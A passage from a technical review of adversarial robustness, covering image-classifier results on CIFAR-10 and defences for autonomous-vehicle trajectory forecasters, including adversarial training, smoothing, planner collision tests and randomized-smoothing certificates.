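With $\tau=0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. It works like an ensemble of earlier versions of the network, which have similar accuracy but make different mistakes. Averaging helps less if robust overfitting has already damaged the recent versions. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, prevented the decline in robustness. Without averaging, its best result was about the same as with ordinary cropping, but with averaging it was 3 percentage points better. MixUp, which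 blends whole images, also prevented the decline but gained only 0.9 points, because it lowered the robustness of the individual versions.

CutMix images still resemble the originals closely. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the same team therefore added images from a diffusion model that they had trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. These are their best results on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, without real images from outside the dataset:

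| Augmentation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Cropping only (earlier record) | 57.1% |
| CutMix | 60.1% |
| Generated images | 63.6% |
| Generated images and CutMix | 64.2% |

Later teams generated far more images. Datasets of up to 50 million generated images helped raise the record to about 71 per cent, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent with 300 million images and a larger training budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed RobustBench data on 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 and lists a maximum of 75.3 per cent.

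Recent gains from changes in method are smaller. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers using a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. In a network smaller than those with the record results, this raised accuracy under attack from 67.3 to 67.9 per cent and accuracy on ordinary images from 92.4 to 93.2 per cent.

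Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with further scaling, accuracy on attacked images would level off at about 90 per cent. People also scored about 90 per cent on these images in a small study, because some perturbations changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The same problem arises in forecasting when a perturbed approach makes the recorded future impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

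### Kinematic augmentation for trajectories

A forecaster's training tracks can't be cut up and recombined like photographs, because the result may be a path no car could drive. Cao and colleagues follow earlier work on images in aiming for realistic and diverse augmented data. They generate new tracks with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as two wheels in line and computes its path from acceleration and steering.

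The method describes every moment of a track by position, curvature and acceleration. For each vehicle in a scene, it picks one of four directions at random: forward, backward, left or right. It then searches for acceleration and changes in curvature that move the track in that direction without a collision. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=(X-X_{\text{aug}})\cdot\bar d+\gamma\,\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\lVert X_{\text{aug}}-X_i\rVert+1},$$

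where $X$ is the original track, $X_{\text{aug}}$ the new one, $\bar d$ the chosen direction, and the sum runs over the other $n-1$ vehicles. The first term falls as the car moves further in the chosen direction. The second rises as it approaches other traffic, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. A final limit on displacement keeps the car in its lane.

The collision term discourages collisions without ruling them out. A neighbour contributes 1 to the sum at zero distance, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.09 at 10 metres. Because the formula averages over all neighbours, a single near miss in a busy scene barely changes the objective unless $\gamma$ is large.

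This augmentation is random in that the direction is random and the search doesn't use the forecaster's errors. Unlike independent noise at each position, it produces smooth, sustained deviations of the kind attackers can drive. Cao and colleagues then attack both these tracks and the recorded ones during adversarial training. In their comparison of components, adding the augmentation lowered the error on ordinary tracks by about 4 per cent but hardly changed the error under attack. They didn't test the augmentation without adversarial training, so it's unclear how much protection it would give on its own.

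### The costs of adversarial training

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training update take nine times as much computation. For forecasters, two steps may be enough, because Cao and colleagues found similar results for every number of steps they tried except one, which did worse. Two extra passes through the network roughly triple the computation, and only during training. Cao and colleagues still describe the process as computationally heavy and used a reduced forecaster for their detailed comparisons, but a car maker probably has enough computing power for it.

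For a car, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs is probably the more serious drawback. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined for the same type of attack, adversarially trained networks scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on ordinary images than standard networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the difference was 8.5 points. The best robust models lose less accuracy. The one with the 75.3 per cent record reaches 93.6 per cent on ordinary images, compared with 95 to 96 per cent for standard networks of the same family. That comparison may understate the loss, since robust networks often train on extra data that the standard ones didn't have.

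A small model shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose $n$ observations all equal a car's true sideways movement, whose root-mean-square size is 1 metre, and a forecaster outputs $w$ times their average. The attacker may change every observation by up to 1 metre. Under squared error, random augmentation gives $w=3n/(3n+1)$, or 0.97 for twelve observations, which preserves 97 per cent of both the genuine movement and the attacker's influence. Adversarial training gives $w=0.5$ for any $n$, provided that the movements vary in size. This halves the attacker's influence, but the forecaster then predicts only half of every genuine movement. In the straight-line example, adversarial training could reduce sensitivity without losing accuracy because equally accurate, flatter forecasters existed, but there are none in this model.

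Forecasters seem to have some room for improvement between these extremes. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, plain adversarial training raised the error on ordinary tracks by about a third, while their full method raised it by 3 to 6 per cent. The full method adds augmentation, a loss on unperturbed tracks, and a penalty on how much the attack changes the network's internal summary of the history.

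Both kinds of training can also make a network less accurate on inputs that neither was meant for. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training and Gaussian noise both reduced accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained network scored 55 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the ordinary network.

Adversarial training also depends on the attack it uses, as the ME-Net results suggested. Attacks on forecasters that sample random latent variables are especially likely to be weak, because the gradients are noisy. Cao and colleagues replace the random draw with the mean of its distribution while they compute the attack, which gives it a consistent gradient. In their tests, this worked better than attacking only one part of the network.

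Training against a strong attack doesn't prepare a network for every other kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that leading image models remain vulnerable to shifts and rotations. When Cao and colleagues also tested their trained forecasters against Zhang and colleagues' attack, their method again had the lowest error under attack. This is only limited evidence that the defence carries over to other attacks, because that attack adds physical constraints and did less damage even to the undefended models. A better test would use perturbations or attack goals that training had not covered, such as pushing the forecast into a particular lane.

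## Smoothing and augmentation tested on trajectory forecasters

Three papers from 2022 added smoothing and augmentation to real forecasters and then attacked the defended models. They use different networks, datasets and attack limits, so comparing their errors in metres would mean little. The percentage changes are easier to compare, and they are surprisingly similar for the same defences.

### The undefended forecasters

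Zhang and colleagues attacked three forecasters. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ adds headings, and Trajectron++ adds the vehicle's dynamics and, where available, a map. The attacks used 100 random scenes from each of the Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes datasets. With a 1-metre bound and limits on speed and acceleration, PGD raised ADE by an average of 167 per cent. In 62 per cent of the attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane.

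On Apolloscape, where they later tested the defences, the most accurate forecaster on ordinary tracks was also the one whose error grew most:

| Forecaster | ADE (m) | Robust ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 | 5.64 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 | 7.14 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 | 7.11 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the models use their inputs. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so perturbing the earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ computes speeds and accelerations from the whole track, so changing any position affects them.

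The attack raised ADE by 86 per cent even when perturbations were limited to 20 centimetres. A perturbation that had to mislead every forecast for three seconds raised ADE by 142 per cent, compared with 239 per cent for one that had to mislead only a single forecast. Removing every other vehicle from the scene made no clear difference, and an attacker who had to predict the surrounding traffic did 95 per cent as much damage as one who knew its movements in advance.

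The black-box attack, particle swarm optimisation, did about as much damage as PGD on Apolloscape. This is mildly reassuring, because a query attack that clearly beat PGD would have suggested that the gradients were useless. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the small search space, which has only a few coordinates and tight physical limits. They report this comparison only for the undefended forecasters.

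Perturbations computed for one forecaster did much less damage to another. The transfer score in the same paper is the error on the target forecaster divided by the error on the one the attack was designed for, averaged over six error measures. For perturbations designed against GRIP++, the score was 61 per cent on FQA and 16 per cent on Trajectron++. These perturbations probably did almost no damage to Trajectron++, because its ADE without an attack is already 18 per cent of GRIP++'s error under attack. A defence tested only with transferred perturbations could look excellent simply because the perturbations transfer poorly.

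### The same forecasters with defences

Zhang and colleagues tested filter smoothing against an adaptive attack. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and applied the filter to every prediction during the PGD search, so the gradient included the filter's effect.

Augmentation combined with smoothing in both training and use cut the error under attack by 26 per cent and raised the error on ordinary tracks by 11 per cent. Smoothing a finished model's inputs cut the error under attack by 13 per cent and raised the ordinary error by 28 per cent. When a detector chose which tracks to smooth, the figures were 12 and 6 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives the best reduction as 28 per cent. The results section has 26, which is the safer figure to quote.)

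These averages cover three forecasters that responded differently. Augmentation helped Trajectron++, reducing its error under attack by 24 per cent, while smoothing helped FQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++, a complicated network, had overfitted its training tracks, which augmentation corrects. FQA is closer to underfitting, so more varied data do little for it, but smoothing directly weakens the perturbation of the two positions FQA depends on. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with three networks.

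The percentages for ordinary tracks are less reliable than those for attacked ones. Unless they specify otherwise, Zhang and colleagues average over six measures: ADE, FDE and the deviations to the left, right, front and rear. On ordinary Apolloscape tracks, GRIP++ deviates by an average of 1.3 centimetres to the right and minus 1.3 to the left, which is so close to zero that a percentage change in either figure means very little.

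Averaged over the three forecasters, ADE is 1.88 metres without an attack and 6.63 metres with one. If the percentages apply to ADE, the combined defence lowers the error under attack to about 4.9 metres, still more than twice the error without an attack. It reduces the error by 1.72 metres on each attacked forecast and adds 0.21 metres on each ordinary one, so it lowers the average error only if more than about 11 per cent of all forecasts are under attack. The threshold is 12 per cent for smoothing flagged tracks and 38 per cent for smoothing everything.

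No road has that many attackers. Average error isn't the same as danger, because one error of 6 metres may cause a crash when thirty errors of 20 centimetres would not. But defending the method on those grounds requires evidence of what the planner does with the forecasts, which average error doesn't show.

The results with the detector look as if the attacker made no attempt to evade it. Smoothing every track reduced the error by 13 per cent, and the detector flagged 88 per cent of attacked tracks. If attackers ignored the detector, the reduction should be about 0.88 × 13, or 11 per cent, which is close to the reported 12. If an attacker evaded the detector, the benefit would depend on how much harm tracks below its threshold can do. The detector also flags 27 per cent of ordinary tracks, so if one track in a thousand belonged to an attacker, only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine.

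Zhang and colleagues report no static attack on the defended forecasters, so $R_s$ is missing and we cannot calculate what share of the apparent protection survived adaptive attack. They also report no particle swarm results for these forecasters, although a query attack would have been an easy way to check whether augmentation had distorted the gradients.

### Two scenes

In the case study of the fake lane change described at the start, the attack increased the forecast's average deviation to the left from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the planner commanded braking at 12 m/s². Augmentation and smoothing during training reduced the deviation to 0.91 metres and the braking to 6 m/s². The forecast path still crossed the victim's lane, and a following driver would still have to react quickly to the braking.

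The combined defence failed in the scene where the attacker hides a real lane change (see the section on filtering). The attack doubled the rightward deviation from 0.61 to 1.22 metres.

The sideways deviations in both scenes are below the half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres, yet one attack caused an emergency stop and the other concealed a lane change. A defence that brings the deviation below 1.85 metres therefore doesn't necessarily make the situation safe.

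### Obfuscated gradients without a defence

Cao and colleagues worked with forecasters that have a problem before anyone adds a defence. AgentFormer, their main example, draws random latent variables to produce several candidate paths. It uses the history $X$ to compute a mean $\mu(X)$ and a spread $\sigma(X)$, then draws

$$Z^{(k)}=\mu(X)+\sigma(X)\,\eta^{(k)},$$

where $\eta^{(k)}$ is fresh normal noise for candidate $k$. A decoder $G$ turns the history and each $Z^{(k)}$ into a path. The randomness has nothing to do with security. It is there because a driver at a junction may turn or go straight, and one path can't represent both.

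An attacker who runs PGD on this model gets a different gradient at every step, even for the same input. Best-of-five scoring makes this worse, because every round has five new candidates. The Deterministic Attack removes the noise and uses the mean instead:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \big\lVert G\big(X+\delta,\ \mu(X+\delta)\big)-Y\big\rVert^2 .$$

The perturbation still affects $\mu$, so the gradient passes through the complete network, and two runs from the same point give the same direction.

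Strictly, this attack targets a different model, because it replaces the random draw in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Doing that ruined the attack on thermometer encoding, but it apparently does much less harm here, since the mean is a typical draw and the perturbations carry over to the sampled candidates. It could do more harm with other forecasters. Suppose a forecaster predicts a lane change whenever the newest offset plus a standard normal draw exceeds 1 metre. With the draw fixed at its mean of zero, shifting the offset from 0 to 0.9 metres doesn't change the prediction. With random draws, the same shift raises the share of candidates that show a lane change from 16 to 46 per cent. A careful tester would therefore run EOT over the latent draws as well.

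The best evidence for the method comes from using it in training. Cao and colleagues trained a reduced version of AgentFormer, without the map and with fewer layers, against several attacks. They compared the Deterministic Attack with two others that also avoid random draws. The Latent Attack tries to change the distribution of $Z$, and the Context Attack tries to change the network's internal summary of the history. These are the errors at a 1-metre bound, scored on the best of five candidates:

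| Training | ADE (m) | Robust ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracks only | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Context Attack | 2.59 | 4.78 |
| Latent Attack | 2.70 | 4.71 |
| Deterministic Attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| RobustTraj (Deterministic Attack with all additions) | 2.11 | 3.82 |

RobustTraj, the complete method, adds the losses and the kinematic augmentation described in the previous section, but most of the gain in robustness came before those additions. Naive adversarial training, which leaves the random draws in place, lowered the error under attack by 2.3 metres. Switching to the Deterministic Attack lowered it by almost 5 metres more, and everything else contributed half a metre. The choice of deterministic attack mattered far less than whether the attack was deterministic.

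The additions mainly restore accuracy on ordinary tracks. Cao and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with an experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a generative network to complete a digit from its top-left quarter. When they trained it on adversarially perturbed quarters, it learned to disregard them and drew the same digit whatever the quarter showed. A forecaster that ignored a car's recent movements would likewise be perfectly robust but useless. The penalty on changes in the internal summary and the extra loss on unperturbed tracks are meant to keep the network from learning to ignore those movements.

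### RobustTraj and the earlier defences

Cao and colleagues then compared RobustTraj with the defences of Zhang and colleagues on nuScenes. Their main attack is PGD with 20 steps and a limit on each coordinate, but no limits on speed or acceleration. They also ran the constrained attack that Zhang and colleagues had designed, though not against every defence. These are the results for the full AgentFormer, again with the best of five candidates and a bound of 1 metre:

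| Defence | ADE (m) | Robust ADE (m) | Robust ADE, constrained attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Augmentation | 2.08 | 7.22 | – |
| Train-time smoothing | 2.13 | 6.79 | – |
| Test-time smoothing | 2.41 | 7.44 | – |
| Augmentation and train-time smoothing | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Detection, then smoothing | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
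| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

RobustTraj has by far the lowest error in both attack columns and loses the least accuracy on ordinary tracks. Its error under the main attack is 57 per cent lower than that of the best earlier defence, although the paper's text gives 45 per cent, which doesn't match its table. Naive adversarial training, which uses a poor attack, does slightly worse on this forecaster than augmentation with smoothing and loses more accuracy. It does better than they do on Social-GAN, an older forecaster, with an error of 14.63 metres compared with 16.14.

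ADE slightly understates how vulnerable RobustTraj is to attack. Cao and colleagues also report the miss rate, the share of cases in which no candidate stays close enough to the true path. The attack raises the miss rate from 29 to 88 per cent for the undefended AgentFormer and from 31 to 51 per cent for RobustTraj.

When the bound doubles from 0.5 to 1 metre, the undefended AgentFormer's error under attack rises from 5.09 to 8.57 metres, while RobustTraj's rises only from 2.73 to 2.86. An error that stops growing with the bound is one sign of obfuscated gradients. The two RobustTraj figures could instead come from separate networks, each trained for its own bound, as the difference in ordinary ADE between the bounds suggests. But a penalty that keeps the internal summary stable could also flatten the gradients an attacker follows. Cao and colleagues checked that 20 steps were enough for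 PGD to converge, but PGD can converge even when gradients are obfuscated. A query attack on RobustTraj would be more informative.

### Did an adaptive attack weaken the earlier defences?

Cao and colleagues write that augmentation and smoothing are less effective against adaptive attacks, citing a 2018 study of image defences by Athalye and colleagues. That study gives good reason to suspect a preprocessor, but it appeared four years before anyone proposed these defences for forecasters, so it did not measure how well they work there. Zhang and colleagues had already tested smoothing on forecasters against an attacker who could differentiate through the filter.

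The paper doesn't make clear whether PGD followed the gradient through the smoothing step in the new experiments, so the figures for smoothing may not come from an adaptive attack. If PGD used the gradient of the network alone, the attack was static, and an adaptive one could cause larger errors with smoothing than the table shows. Only the code behind the experiments could confirm which attack was used.

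The numbers themselves give some guidance. If a stronger attack had exposed the earlier defences, the reductions should be smaller than those Zhang and colleagues reported. They are nearly identical:

| Defence | Change under attack, Zhang and colleagues | Change under attack, Cao and colleagues | Change on ordinary tracks, Zhang and colleagues | Change on ordinary tracks, Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
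| Augmentation and train-time smoothing | −26% | −23% | +11% | +15% |
| Test-time smoothing | −13% | −13% | +28% | +30% |
| Detection, then smoothing | −12% | −11% | +6% | +9% |

The figures for Cao and colleagues follow from the AgentFormer table above. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the forecasters, dataset, scoring and attack limits all differ. For the other two forecasters in the same comparison, the combined defence reduced the error by 20 and 22 per cent, and test-time smoothing reduced it by 14 and 26 per cent. The defences gave about the same modest protection in both papers, so nothing here suggests that a better attack made them much less effective. Cao and colleagues did show that adversarial training with a suitable attack protects much better.

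Cao and colleagues describe the baseline in the augmentation row as augmentation with adversarial examples and attribute it to Zhang and colleagues, who added random perturbations and explicitly decided against adversarial training. The description may just be loosely worded. If it is literal, the baseline is a different method, possibly a stronger one, and the 7.22 metres is weak evidence about random augmentation.

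### Attacks that a car could drive

The constrained attack matters more for real traffic, and its results are less favourable to the defence. Under this attack, AgentFormer's error was 3.44 metres with augmentation and smoothing, compared with 3.34 with no defence. The difference is too small to show that the defence does harm. In the same paper's results, the reduced AgentFormer with test-time smoothing has two errors on ordinary tracks, 2.97 and 3.07 metres, one for each attack bound. Neither the filter nor an ordinary track depends on the bound, so a difference of about 3 per cent may be only variation between runs.

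The results for the other forecasters and bounds support the same reading. In five of the six comparisons (three forecasters at two bounds each), the combined defence changed the error by between −1 and +4 per cent. It helped noticeably only for the reduced AgentFormer at the 1-metre bound, where it lowered the error from 4.61 to 4.04 metres. RobustTraj lowered the error by 18 to 46 per cent across all six comparisons.

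For AgentFormer at 1 metre, the combined defence reduces the error added by the attack from 1.48 metres to 1.31 metres. But the defence itself adds 0.27 metres to the error on ordinary tracks, which more than cancels the benefit.

This contrasts with the 26 per cent that Zhang and colleagues measured on Apolloscape with the same kind of attack, and the datasets may explain part of the difference. The attack's acceleration limits follow each dataset's statistics, and Zhang and colleagues list much tighter ones for nuScenes, at 0.94 m/s² sideways and 2.55 m/s² along the direction of travel. By the identity derived earlier, if a car otherwise drives steadily, a three-point average can shift a middle position by at most 8 centimetres sideways and 21 lengthwise under these limits, compared with 16 and 83 on Apolloscape. If Cao and colleagues used the nuScenes limits, those limits had already ruled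 out most of the perturbation that the filter could remove.

Physical limits on the attack also protect the forecaster more than any of the earlier defences. Cao and colleagues calculate that the constrained attack adds 78 per cent less error to the undefended AgentFormer than the unconstrained one. Cao and colleagues' drivable attack in *AdvDO* raised the prediction error on nuScenes by 50 per cent. Some of this difference may come from weaker searches, since Zhang and colleagues shrink the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds one limit.

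### Attacks with different goals

Zhang and colleagues had rejected adversarial training partly because they expected a model trained against one attack goal to do poorly against others. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, tested exactly that. They used the feature extractor of LaneGCN, a forecaster that represents lanes as a graph, and three attacks with a 1-metre bound. One maximises ADE, one pushes the forecast to the right and one pushes it forward. These are the errors on Argoverse 1, a dataset of urban driving in American cities, for standard adversarial training:

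| Trained against | Error under ADE attack (m) | Error under sideways attack (m) | Error under lengthwise attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.17 | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| ADE attack | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| Sideways attack | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Lengthwise attack | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |

The worry was partly justified, since training against the sideways attack left most of the error from the lengthwise one. But every version of training helped against every attack, and training against the lengthwise attack was best or nearly best in all three columns. It even beat training against the ADE attack on that attack's own measure. This may be because an attack on ADE has no fixed direction and searches less effectively, so it provides weaker training examples.

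Jiao and colleagues propose SSAT, a method that gives the network something like class labels. It reserves part of the network's internal representation for lengthwise behaviour, described by the time gap to the vehicle in front, and part for sideways intention (straight on, left or right). The remaining variables have no assigned meaning. Adversarial training penalises errors in both the predicted path and the intention, with more weight on the intention. SSAT reduced the error in every test, but accuracy on ordinary tracks fell.

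The comparison also includes both kinds of smoothing and random augmentation. The results for Argoverse 2, a later dataset from the same project, show how much a verdict can depend on the attack:

| Defence | ADE attack (m) | Sideways attack (m) | Lengthwise attack (m) | ADE, no attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.52 | 1.27 | 3.17 | 0.79 |
| Train-time smoothing | 4.32 | 1.27 | 3.00 | 0.83 |
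| Test-time smoothing | 3.51 | 0.89 | 2.42 | 1.23 |
| Random augmentation | 3.52 | 1.21 | 4.24 | 0.97 |
| Standard adversarial training | 3.67 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| SSAT | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

Judged by the first and last columns alone, random augmentation is better than standard adversarial training. It has a lower error both under the ADE attack and on ordinary tracks. Under the lengthwise attack, it is a third worse than having no defence. That result may be a fluke, because on the other two datasets augmentation reduced the lengthwise error slightly, from 3.78 to 3.24 metres and from 3.42 to 3.21. Either way, one attack goal isn't enough to judge it. (For the two adversarial methods, Jiao and colleagues average over networks trained against the three attacks.)

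Another form of augmentation, this one data-driven, adds noise to the network's internal description of a track and decodes a new track from it. It worked well against sideways attacks but greatly increased the error on ordinary tracks, from 1.43 to 2.50 metres on Argoverse 1 and from 0.79 to 1.99 metres on Argoverse 2.

In eight of nine comparisons, smoothing only at prediction time protected better than smoothing during both training and prediction. The exception was the lengthwise attack on Argoverse 1. A network trained on smoothed tracks may learn to undo the filter, which would explain the general pattern. However, smoothing only at prediction time increased error on ordinary Argoverse 2 tracks by 56 per cent. When a car brakes at 3 m/s² and the data arrive ten times per second, a three-point average moves a middle position by only a centimetre. Most of the extra error therefore probably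 comes from the newest position, where the average has no later neighbour.

The filter also helps surprisingly much at this sampling rate, given that it leaves slow perturbations almost untouched. This may be because the only limit that Jiao and colleagues specify for the attack is on the distance between the original and altered positions. An attacker with only that limit could move a car from 1 metre left of its path to 1 metre right and back every fifth of a second, which would take accelerations of 400 m/s². If the attacks contained anything like this, part of the measured benefit comes from removing movements that no car could make. Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system, but don't say whether the gradients passed through the filter, so the figures for smoothing may also be too favourable.

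Jiao and colleagues say that a sideways deviation of 0.3 metres is generally enough to enter the next lane on local roads in the United States. None of the defences they compare keeps the sideways error under attack below that threshold. The lowest is 0.41 metres, for SSAT on Apolloscape.

### Collisions in the planner

Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner to test whether better forecasts prevent accidents. The planner proposes candidate paths along the road and chooses its controls by repeatedly optimising over the next few seconds. The researchers attacked several consecutive forecasts together, summing the errors so that a single perturbed track had to mislead all of them. They call this EOT, although the sum is over successive moments rather than random draws. The simulated car followed the planner's decisions, while the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

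The undefended forecaster led to collisions in ten cases, and the RobustTraj version avoided all ten. In a scene the paper illustrates, the car with augmentation and train-time smoothing still crashed. Without a collision count for that defence, this scene shows only that it can fail.

The paper's introduction claims that RobustTraj reduces serious accidents by 100 per cent. This claim should be discounted somewhat because it rests on these ten cases, all of which the undefended forecaster failed. The comparison therefore leaves out scenes where that forecaster did well and RobustTraj might have caused a collision. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, zero collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four. The traffic was also replayed, whereas real drivers would brake or swerve, which could prevent some collisions and cause others.

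Still, this is the right kind of test, because the error columns can't show whether lowering Robust ADE from 8.57 to 6.62 metres prevents any accidents. The illustrated crash suggests that such a reduction may often be too small. A full comparison would attack each defended version separately in the same scenes and count collisions and needless emergency stops.

### A test on a real car

Newer work has measured attacks in conditions closer to real driving, but without testing these defences. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three kinds of network on an Audi Q8 at three intersections. The networks predict the car's own path over the next 20 time steps from 97 numbers that describe its motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. The predictions didn't control the car. Without an attack, the final error was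 below 10 centimetres. An attack with one gradient step raised it to between 1.9 and 3 metres, and ten-step PGD raised it to between 5.2 and 8 metres. Iteration clearly made the attack stronger, as it should when gradients are informative.

The 8-metre figure isn't comparable with those for displaced tracks. The attacker in this test would have to break into the car's computer to change the numbers inside it, and may change each one by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. For a neighbour's position, that is 5 centimetres. For lane curvature, if it is measured in the usual unit of 1/metre, that turns a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius. The largest errors may come from a few inputs like curvature, and Mohan and colleagues plan to attack the groups of inputs separately to find out.

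They also leave defences to future work, including some form of smoothing over the state. The moving average wouldn't work with these networks as they are, because each prediction uses a single snapshot, with no earlier positions to average. A designer would first have to store a history, and the attacker could then perturb every entry in it.

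## Randomized smoothing and its guarantees for forecasters

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size can push the prediction outside a stated range, so a better attack can't overturn it. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of the input and aggregates the predictions, can provide a certificate for almost any network. The moving average and random augmentation don't provide one.

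### The certified radius for classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for classifiers. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

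$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and two classes, a 90 per cent majority gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99 per cent majority gives 1.16.

The proof treats a perturbation as a shift in the centre of the noise. Among all networks that choose class A for a share $p_A$ of the original noisy copies, the one whose share falls most after the shift has a straight boundary perpendicular to it. Even in that network, class A keeps its majority until the shift reaches $R$. Since the real network could be this one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error has the same form, but it is only approximate for an ordinary network.

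A certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore count only images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. On ImageNet, they certified 49 per cent of images against perturbations of length 0.5, using a classifier with 67 per cent ordinary accuracy. At length 3, they certified 12 per cent, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 per cent. The method works only if the network can recognise noisy images, so they trained it on images with the same random noise, which raises $p_A$.

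Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the proof relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. At the same confidence, even if every copy gets the same label, the largest possible radius is $0.55\sigma$ with 20 copies, $1.5\sigma$ with 100 and $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000.

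### The median version for forecasts

A forecaster outputs positions, and averaging its forecasts over noisy inputs gives a weak guarantee. The bound depends on the full range of possible outputs, because a few extreme forecasts could move the average a long way. Suppose a coordinate can lie anywhere between −50 and 50 metres and the average forecast is zero. For a perturbation of length $\sigma$, the bound guarantees only that the average stays within 34 metres of zero, even if all the noisy forecasts lie within 10 centimetres of each other.

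Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, avoided this by using the median. They were certifying the corners of the boxes that an object detector draws, but the result applies to any numerical output. Let $q_p(X)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts for history $X$ lies. For any perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $e$,

$$q_{\Phi(-e/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ q_{0.5}(X+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(e/\sigma)}(X).$$

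This follows from the result for classifiers. For any threshold, each noisy forecast is either below it or not, so a perturbation can change the share below it only by a limited amount. The width of the guarantee now depends on how closely the noisy forecasts agree, and the output range doesn't need to be limited.

### A worked example

Take noise of 0.5 metres in every coordinate. The guarantee for the median forecast is then as follows:

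| Total length of the perturbation (m) | Percentiles of the noisy forecasts that bound the median |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42nd and 58th |
| 0.25 | 31st and 69th |
| 0.5 | 16th and 84th |
| 1 | 2nd and 98th |
| 2.45 | 0.00005th and 99.99995th |

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements. A length of half a metre could come from moving one position by half a metre or six positions by about 20 centimetres each. Moving all six by one metre gives $\sqrt6=2.45$ metres, the last row. The guarantee is then almost useless, because only about one noisy forecast in two million lies below the lower limit. If the 1-metre bound applies to each coordinate, as in the tests by Cao and colleagues, the length can reach 3.46 metres, and that share of forecasts falls to about two in a trillion.

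Limits on acceleration help somewhat. The smooth swerve that peaks at 97 centimetres (see the section on filtering) has a length of 1.74 metres, so the relevant share is about one in 4,000. A tester could estimate that share with enough samples, but the range would still be wide.

More noise brings the percentiles closer to the middle, but it also spreads out the forecasts. For the forecaster that repeats the last step, $2s_6-s_5$, the two effects cancel exactly. Its noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\,\sigma$, so the limits lie $\sqrt5\,e$ on either side of the median whatever $\sigma$ is. For a total length of 0.5 metres, this distance is 1.12 metres, which is the true worst case. For 2.45 metres, it is 5.48 metres, although an attacker who can move each position by up to 1 metre can shift the forecast by at most 3 metres. The limits are wider than that because the certificate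 also has to cover an attacker who puts the whole 2.45 metres into the last two positions.

Smoothing can therefore narrow the guarantee only where the network's response isn't linear, for example where a small shift in the input makes the forecast jump. With unlimited noise, the forecast would be completely stable but useless, because it would be the same for every history.

### Guaranteed boxes around pedestrian forecasts

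Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied both the average and the median to forecasters of pedestrian movement. They made 100 noisy copies of nine observed positions, passed each copy through a denoiser and then the forecaster, and took the median of each output coordinate. Percentiles of the outputs gave a box around each of the twelve future positions. The average needs an output range, so they used the smallest and largest forecasts on the training data as limits and clipped any forecast outside them. Even so, the median gave considerably smaller boxes.

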